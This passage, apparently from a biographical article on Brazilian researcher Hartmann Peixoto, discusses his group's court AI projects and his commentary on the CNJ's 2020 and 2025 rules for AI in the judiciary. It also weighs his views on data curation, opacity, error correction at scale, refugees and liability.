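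ConFIA aims to certify that AI systems used in law meet ethical standards. The group planned to develop its own theoretical framework, train researchers and then write the criteria and protocols for certification. DR.IA does not name any system it has certified. Hartmann Peixoto and Bonat write that Victor, Mandamus, JuLIA and ConFIA all follow the group's ethical parameters. This is the group's judgment of its own work until ConFIA produces criteria that others can apply.

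ADA deals with substantive representation in dataset curation, the work of choosing, labelling and checking the examples a system learns from. It is the least documented of the group's projects. Hartmann Peixoto listed it in 2020, but he and Bonat did not include it among the four projects they described in 2023. ADA, JuLIA and ConFIA appear to have remained research plans, while the other two of the original five projects, Victor and Mandamus, became tools in courts.

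The group has also proposed work with other institutions. DR.IA's *The AI for United Nations Development Programme (UNDP)/The National Council of Justice* outlines a tool to help trial judges find higher-court precedents that apply to their cases. DR.IA's *The ALEI/Federal Justice Project* proposes an AI platform and research centre for the federal courts in Brasília. The platform would identify what stage a case has reached, automate repetitive steps and group similar cases for judges to decide in batches. It would also search for relevant case law to help prepare draft votes, which would bring the group's software closer to the judge's reasoning than Victor or Mandamus. DR.IA reports no deployment of either tool.

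More recently, Hartmann Peixoto supervised Rosario's *O Uso de Inteligência Artificial no Poder Judiciário Brasileiro* (2024), which examines the ethics of Sabiá, another research and development project for the courts. Supervising this research does not by itself make Sabiá a DR.IA project.

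## Ethics rules for AI in the courts and his views on risk

On 22 November 2019 the CNJ set up a working group to study AI in the courts and propose rules for it. Hartmann Peixoto was one of its nine members and the only one listed as a university professor. He and a legislative consultant from the Senate were the only members from outside the courts and the CNJ. The other members included an appellate judge from Rondônia, whose court had developed the Sinapses platform.

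The CNJ issued Resolution 332 on 21 August 2020. The text does not attribute any article to a member of the group, so Hartmann Peixoto's contribution is unknown. In his 2020 book, he reprints all 31 articles with brief comments and calls the resolution a pioneering initiative.

### Resolution 332 and his commentary

The main requirements and his remarks on them were these:

| Articles | What the courts had to do | Hartmann Peixoto's comment |
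|---|---|---|
| 7 | Check each model for prejudice before use, correct any bias, and withdraw the model if they could not remove it | Bad experiences abroad made discrimination a central concern, and seals of approval fit what research recommends |
| 8 | State a model's aims, document its risks, and explain any decision it proposes well enough for a human authority to audit | The clear treatment of transparency is among the resolution's most important points |
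| 10 | Report AI projects to the CNJ, avoid duplicating other courts' work, and deposit models in Sinapses | The chapter promotes cooperation |
| 17–19 | Leave judges and staff free to reject a proposal, and tell outside users about the system | AI should take over tedious work and stay open to review by staff |
| 23 | Avoid encouraging AI in criminal cases, especially to predict decisions | Studies abroad report serious cases of prejudice, but the exceptions could bring benefits |

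Article 19 also affected the choice of technology. For a system that helps judges write decisions, the main criterion had to be how well the steps behind a result can be explained. That favours simple models over deep neural networks, even if the networks are more accurate.

The exceptions in article 23 cover calculating sentences and limitation periods, checking for earlier convictions and sorting files. A model that checks for earlier convictions must not point to a harsher conclusion than the judge would have reached without it. This safeguard is hard to apply unless the judge writes down a conclusion before seeing the model's output. Hartmann Peixoto does not discuss this problem.

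He does not criticise any of the articles, though he writes that transparency does not mean opening everything to everyone, because other principles such as privacy also apply. Since he helped prepare the rules, his commentary is more useful for understanding their purpose than for judging their quality.

The resolution did not bind the STF, which uses Victor, his best-known project. Barroso and Mello explain that the CNJ supervises 91 courts and that the STF is the only court outside its authority. They add that the STF has adopted similar standards. But Victor was never subject to article 25, which requires courts to account for a system's performance and risk of error. Mandamus was subject to it because it runs in state courts and the resolution also covered projects already under way.

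### The 2025 rules for generative AI

The CNJ wrote Resolution 332 for tools that courts built themselves or with partners. ChatGPT and similar services allowed any judge to use AI without the court's involvement. In the CNJ's *Procedimento de Controle Administrativo* (2023), Fábio de Oliveira Ribeiro petitioned the council to prohibit judges from using ChatGPT to write procedural documents. The CNJ rejected the petition and noted that a new working group was already studying the subject. In September 2024, in a challenge related to the petition, a panel of the STF accepted that courts may use AI as long as judges and staff remain personally responsible for decisions issued in their name.

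Hartmann Peixoto was not in the new group. The CNJ's *Portaria Presidência n. 338, de 30 de novembro de 2023* (2023), as amended in 2024, lists 30 members. Two were UnB professors, Alexandre Veronese and Fernanda de Carvalho Lage. Lage had written a 2020 chapter with Hartmann Peixoto on whether it was time to regulate AI in the courts. Only Bráulio Gusmão, a labour judge, served in both groups.

A study commissioned by the CNJ found that judges and staff used generative AI only occasionally, but their use was growing, and they often chose free public tools over the courts' own. Some staff were unsure whether this was lawful and did not tell their superiors. The study also identified a risk of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much.

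The CNJ's *Resolução nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025) replaced Resolution 332. It sorts AI tools by risk and bans some uses, such as recognising emotions from biometric data or predicting reoffending from personality traits as grounds for a decision. Courts must audit high-risk tools and publish the conclusions of an assessment of their effects on fundamental rights.

Judges and staff may use public language models as an aid, preferably through access that their court provides and monitors. If the court has no suitable tool of its own, they may take out a private subscription. They must then complete training, and may enter confidential documents only if they anonymise them or protect them by other technical means. They may not use private tools for high-risk purposes. The court's internal system must automatically record any use of generative AI in drafting a ruling.

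These rules are more detailed than those of 2020, but in some respects they are weaker on explanation. Resolution 332 required a satisfactory explanation for any proposed decision. The 2025 text defines explainability as a clear understanding of how the AI decides "whenever technically possible", and this may not be possible for a large language model. But under the CNJ's rules, a court may have to stop using a tool that is hard to explain if nobody can correct this.

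Gustavo Rabay Guerra and José Renato Gaziero Cella criticise the 2025 rules on disclosing AI use. Their paper is in *Governo digital, direito e novas tecnologias II* (Pinto and Hartmann Peixoto, 2026), a conference volume that Hartmann Peixoto helped coordinate. The judge who signs a decision may choose whether to mention AI in it, so the parties often cannot tell whether there is anything to challenge. Here the CNJ moved away from Article 18 of Resolution 332, which required courts to tell outside users about AI in the services they received. Hartmann Peixoto had called for putting that article into practice in his commentary. The coordinators' introduction summarises the paper without taking a position on the 2025 rules.

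Any part he had in the 2025 reform was informal. The CNJ held a public hearing in September 2024, but the resolution does not name the speakers. He does not sit on the national committee that oversees the new rules, whose members the CNJ named in *Portaria Presidência nº 270 de 27 de agosto de 2025* (2025). The committee's full seat for civil society went to the STF's secretary of technology. Hartmann Peixoto supervised Amorim (2024), *Estratégias de governança do uso da inteligência artificial no Poder Judiciário brasileiro*, a master's dissertation on governing AI in the courts, although its views are the student's.

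### Data curation and opacity

Hartmann Peixoto accepts that people often cannot explain how an algorithm reached a result, a problem known as algorithmic opacity, but he doubts that this is the main danger. In his 2020 book he links harmful results mainly to poor dataset curation and to a lack of controls that would detect errors and suggest a remedy. A dataset records human habits, including prejudices, and a model trained on it without care will repeat them. He calls curation the most critical activity in AI development because it combines legal knowledge with research method and technical skill.

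This view suits a classifier such as Victor. An analyst can spot a wrong theme by comparing it with the appeal, without knowing anything about the network. If the same mistake recurs, the team can look for its cause in the examples.

However, a classifier can learn the wrong feature even when its training data is correctly labelled and represents the real caseload. Suppose that nearly all the appeals from one court raise the same tax question and have the same letterhead. A classifier could learn to recognise the letterhead instead of the question. It would do well on a test set from the same period but fail when the court changed its letterhead or began to send other kinds of appeal. To find the fault before it caused harm, someone would have to examine which features the model was using, which is difficult when the model is opaque.

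An AI tool's opacity matters more when there is no agreed answer to check its output against. People judge a court's decision largely by its reasons, which Brazil's constitution requires judges to give. Guerra and Cella discuss a ruling from the state court of Minas Gerais that acquitted a man accused of the statutory rape of a 12-year-old girl. In February 2026 it emerged that the lead opinion still contained an instruction to an AI tool to "improve the exposition and reasoning" of a paragraph. Readers could not tell which reasons came from the judge. With mandatory disclosure, they would have known that he had used AI, but not why the tool produced one argument rather than another.

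With generative AI, courts also largely lose the ability to curate training data, because a judge who subscribes to a commercial language model has no say in what it was trained on. Only one of Hartmann Peixoto's two safeguards then remains, control over the results. He never claimed that good data was enough by itself. His argument holds up well for the classifiers that courts were building in 2020, but it is much weaker for tools that write or recommend decisions.

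### Four stages of checking

Hartmann Peixoto's term for AI with adequate safeguards is "robust AI", by which he means AI that is ethically and legally sound, with checks throughout its development and use. He divides the checks into four stages, drawing on a 2015 paper on research priorities by Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark:

1. Verification: developers check that the system meets its formal design requirements and that there is a sound basis for its architecture.
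2. Validation: they ask whether the system is needed, whether it meets ethical requirements, and whether another system would be equally efficient with less risk.
3. Security: they test its resistance to attack, try to prevent foreseeable misuse, and prepare to correct misuse that nobody foresaw.
4. Control: people monitor the system after it enters use, audit and retrain it, and have procedures for taking over from the machine.

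Validation includes a question much like the necessity test in his doctoral thesis, which a measure fails if a less harmful one works equally well. Applied strictly, this question would require a court to compare an AI tool with simpler software before adopting it. With Mandamus, for example, the court could ask whether a fixed table of decisions and warrant types would work as well as a trained model.

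The book does not apply the stages to any court's system. It also does not specify what error rate would make a system fail, who should check it, or whether developers may approve their own work. ConFIA, the group's certification project, was supposed to produce such criteria.

Some of these ideas come from research on the safety of advanced AI, and the book opens with a quotation from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning that AI could destroy humanity. Hartmann Peixoto is concerned with more ordinary harms, such as discrimination and wrong decisions. In their 2019 introduction, Hartmann Peixoto and Silva discuss the threat to humanity in a section on myths about AI.

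### Correction and scale

In the 2020 book, Hartmann Peixoto responds to the fear of biased or arbitrary AI by claiming that robust AI makes all these risks controllable and that people can correct a machine's results more easily than human prejudice.

The claim that a robust system's risks are controllable is close to true by definition, because a system counts as robust only when its safeguards work. In practice, it is hard to find out whether a particular system is robust, because that requires tests and error records that courts often do not publish.

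The claim about correction is better founded. Developers can retrain a model and test it again on the same cases, which nobody can do with a judge. A court that keeps old versions can also rerun them to find which cases a fault affected. Article 14 of Resolution 332 helped by requiring courts to keep a copy of the dataset for every version of a model.

But a machine can also make many more mistakes before anyone notices. Guerra and Cella report that in April 2025 the state court of Maranhão opened an inquiry into a judge who had gone from an average of 80 judgments a month to 969 in one month. The judgments were apparently written with generative AI and showed signs of citing precedents that did not exist. If, for illustration, 5% of a judge's decisions contained a serious error, there would be 4 bad decisions in a month with 80 judgments and about 48 in a month with 969. To keep the number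 at 4, the error rate would have to fall to about 0.4%.

A model's errors also tend to follow a pattern. Different judges have different prejudices, so a person may lose before one and win before another. A national tool with a single bias disadvantages the same group in every court that relies on it.

Retraining a model helps only future parties. To help earlier ones, the court must find and reopen their cases, which may be impossible once a decision is final. Article 7 of Resolution 332 required "corrective measures" after a court found bias, and article 27 required courts to report adverse events to the CNJ, but no article expressly required them to reopen past cases. Hartmann Peixoto's claim therefore holds when a court discovers faults early and can undo their effects. When a system handles many cases quickly and its results are hard to reverse, the scale of the errors can easily outweigh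 the advantage of being able to correct the model.

### Access to justice and refugees

The 2023 article discusses people who may have little chance to correct a mistake. Hartmann Peixoto and Bonat begin with access to justice, which classically meant being able to bring a case with a lawyer and without paying for the court's services. People now also expect a prompt decision on the substance of the dispute. Hartmann Peixoto and Bonat argue that when Brazilian courts introduced electronic files, the courts mostly moved old procedures onto computers without rethinking them. The two researchers hope that AI can do more, perhaps even help construct decisions, but they do not want it to replace judges. They also think that law schools must teach the subject if AI is to work well in the courts.

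They then turn to migration, the subject of Hartmann Peixoto's postdoctoral research. Their main source is *Bots at the Gate*, a 2018 report on Canada by Petra Molnar and Lex Gill. It lists five tasks for AI in an immigration system: sorting applications, producing scores for officials to consider, flagging cases for investigation, recommending whether to approve an application, and making the whole decision.

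Refugees' claims are often complex, and an AI system may miss details that matter. Border authorities also tend to decide quickly, give few reasons and treat transparency as a security risk. A wrong refusal can cost a refugee's life. The authors conclude that using AI in such procedures is at the very least a great risk to fundamental rights. They still see a role for it in handling more than a billion border crossings a year, provided governments explain the risks and allow audits and appeals.

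They require any autonomous system involved in a decision to provide a satisfactory explanation that a competent human authority can audit. This requirement repeats article 8 of Resolution 332 almost word for word and gives explanation more weight than the 2020 book does in its discussion of opacity. The two positions are compatible if "explanation" means reasons that support the result, such as the facts and rules behind a refusal. But a system could produce plausible reasons unrelated to how it reached the result, and an official who checked only those reasons would not discover any bias in the process.

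The article's part on migration relies on other people's research, unlike its account of the group's own projects. It gives no error rates for Canada's system and no comparison with decisions made by officials alone, so it supports caution but does not show whether AI makes refugee decisions worse.

### Regulation and liability

Hartmann Peixoto describes three approaches to AI in the courts. One would prohibit and even criminalise it, and another treats it as a source of profit. He prefers a "more balanced" approach that uses guidelines and encourages good habits to reduce risk. Few people would defend either extreme. It is harder to decide which uses to prohibit, and the CNJ's 2025 rules specify these more precisely than he does. He also wrote a 2020 article with Marina Coutinho on Bill 5,051/2019, an early proposal for regulating AI in Brazil.

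He argues that everyone who develops or uses an AI system should share liability in proportion to their part in it. In his view, anyone who ignores the criteria for robust AI, or misuses a system deliberately or through negligence, should be held individually responsible. He thinks this would help innovation by making people more willing to trust it.

Sharing liability makes sense for a tool like Mandamus, where researchers, court programmers and court staff could each contribute to a wrong warrant. But Hartmann Peixoto does not explain how to divide the damages, or who should pay if everyone followed the rules and the system still failed. The 2025 resolution puts full responsibility for a decision on the judge, even if a language model helped write it. This is simpler for the parties, although it gives developers less reason to prevent errors. Guerra and Cella point out that the resolution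 has no penalty for a judge who fails to review the AI's work.

Congress is considering broader rules in Bill 2,338/2023, Brazil's main AI bill, which would classify systems by risk and govern the liability of those who supply or operate them. According to Barroso and Mello, the Senate had approved the bill by December 2025 and the Chamber of Deputies was examining it. At a conference in Alicante, Spain, in May 2026, Bonat presented a paper criticising the bill for concentrating on privacy and bias while neglecting the water and energy that data centres use. The conference summary does not name her co-authors, so the paper is not evidence of Hartmann Peixoto's view of the bill.

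His own paper at the conference was about generative AI and Brazil's 2026 elections. In the 2020 book he had already warned that convincing forgeries could mislead judges about the facts of a case. The new paper goes beyond false content to consider how a campaign could divide voters into very small groups, use AI to analyse their feelings and generate arguments to suit each group. In their summary, Pinto and Hartmann Peixoto describe this as a possibility, report no measured effect on votes, and call for more research and for regulation. Rules against fake news would not be enough, because a campaign could influence voters this way without telling them anything false.
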